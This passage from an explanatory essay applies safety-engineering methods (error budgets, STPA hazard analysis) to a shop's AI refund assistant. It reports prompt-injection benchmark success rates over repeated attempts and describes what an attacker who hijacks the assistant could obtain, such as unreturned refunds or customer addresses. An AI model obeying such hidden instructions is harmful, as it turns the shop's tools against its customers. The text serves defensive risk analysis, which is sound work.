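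Developers have measured this effect for hidden instructions (prompt injection). Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan developed and ran. The last column shows what would happen if each attempt independently had the same chance of success as the first.

| Attempts | Measured success of the attacker | Success if attempts were independent |
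|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The measured figures rise more slowly because the attempts aren't independent. Some goals are probably hard to reach however often the attacker tries, while others take only a few attempts. This helps defenders somewhat, but an attacker can give up on the hard goals and concentrate on the easy ones. The benchmark uses only strong attacks, so a typical attempt would succeed less often, and newer models may resist better. Even so, reporting only the first row would mislead readers about how well the model resists an attacker who keeps trying.

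None of this would noticeably affect the shop's error budget. A hundred hostile conversations are about 0.04% of the 280,000 that the assistant handles in 28 days, and the one that succeeds uses up only one of the 14,000 failures the budget allows. But the attacker can then reuse or share the method that worked, so the next attempt's chance of success could be close to 100%.

Better resistance to attacks helps, but the required success rate soon becomes too low to demonstrate. To keep an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts below a 1% chance of success, the shop would need to limit the success rate to about one in a million per attempt. Demonstrating that rate would take about three million test attacks without a success, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

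STPA avoids this problem by assuming the worst conditions from the start. The analyst asks what the assistant could do under an attacker's control, rather than how likely an attacker is to gain control. If the assistant can pay only the original card, and no more than the price of an order, the attacker could get refunds without returning purchases, a kind of theft that shops already know how to limit. If it can also read every customer's address, the attacker could obtain those too, which would be much worse.

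### How close to zero

No test can confirm that a loss will never occur, so a budget of zero is a design requirement rather than a measurement. Some risk remains after engineers have met every requirement they thought of, and someone has to decide whether it is small enough.

Klein says that every loss in an analysis is unacceptable by definition, but his team at Google rarely completes an analysis because the first fifth reveals so many problems. The team decides what to repair by considering how many ways a loss could occur and, above all, what prevention would cost. Snover describes the MIT approach as "absolutist" and suited to nuclear plants, where engineers have to solve every problem they find. Google's version is a reasonable compromise for commercial software, but it leaves some scenarios unexamined and others unrepaired, even for losses with a budget of zero.

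Klein also says the team avoids probabilities because they are hard to estimate accurately without many samples. He is right about rare events, but a team that fixes one scenario and leaves another has still judged the second less urgent, usually because it seems less likely or less harmful. Counting the ways a loss could occur is a poor substitute for that judgement, since one common cause can matter more than ten far-fetched ones. Even a rough estimate lets others see and question the judgement.

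The shop can estimate its remaining risk of paying strangers. Assume, as before, that the assistant confuses two customers in one conversation in 50,000, or about 73 times a year, which is once every five days. The refund tool normally keeps these mistakes from sending money to strangers by paying only the original card. Suppose a faulty release disables that rule once every two years, and the shop takes a week to notice. It would pay about 1.4 refunds to strangers in that week, or an average of 0.7 a year.

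Most of that risk comes from the week when the disabled rule goes unnoticed. A disabled rule is a hazard, and the shop can check for it without waiting for a stranger to receive money. If a small program tries every hour to use the refund tool to pay the wrong card on a test account, and raises an alarm if the tool accepts the request, the hazard lasts an hour at most. The expected number of refunds to strangers then falls to about one in 240 years.

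That figure depends on several guesses, and the least reliable is probably that a faulty release would also affect the test account. The estimate covers only accidental mistakes. An attacker who had already learned to control the assistant would not depend on a one-in-50,000 mistake, and in that hour could take up to the remainder of the day's $200,000 limit.
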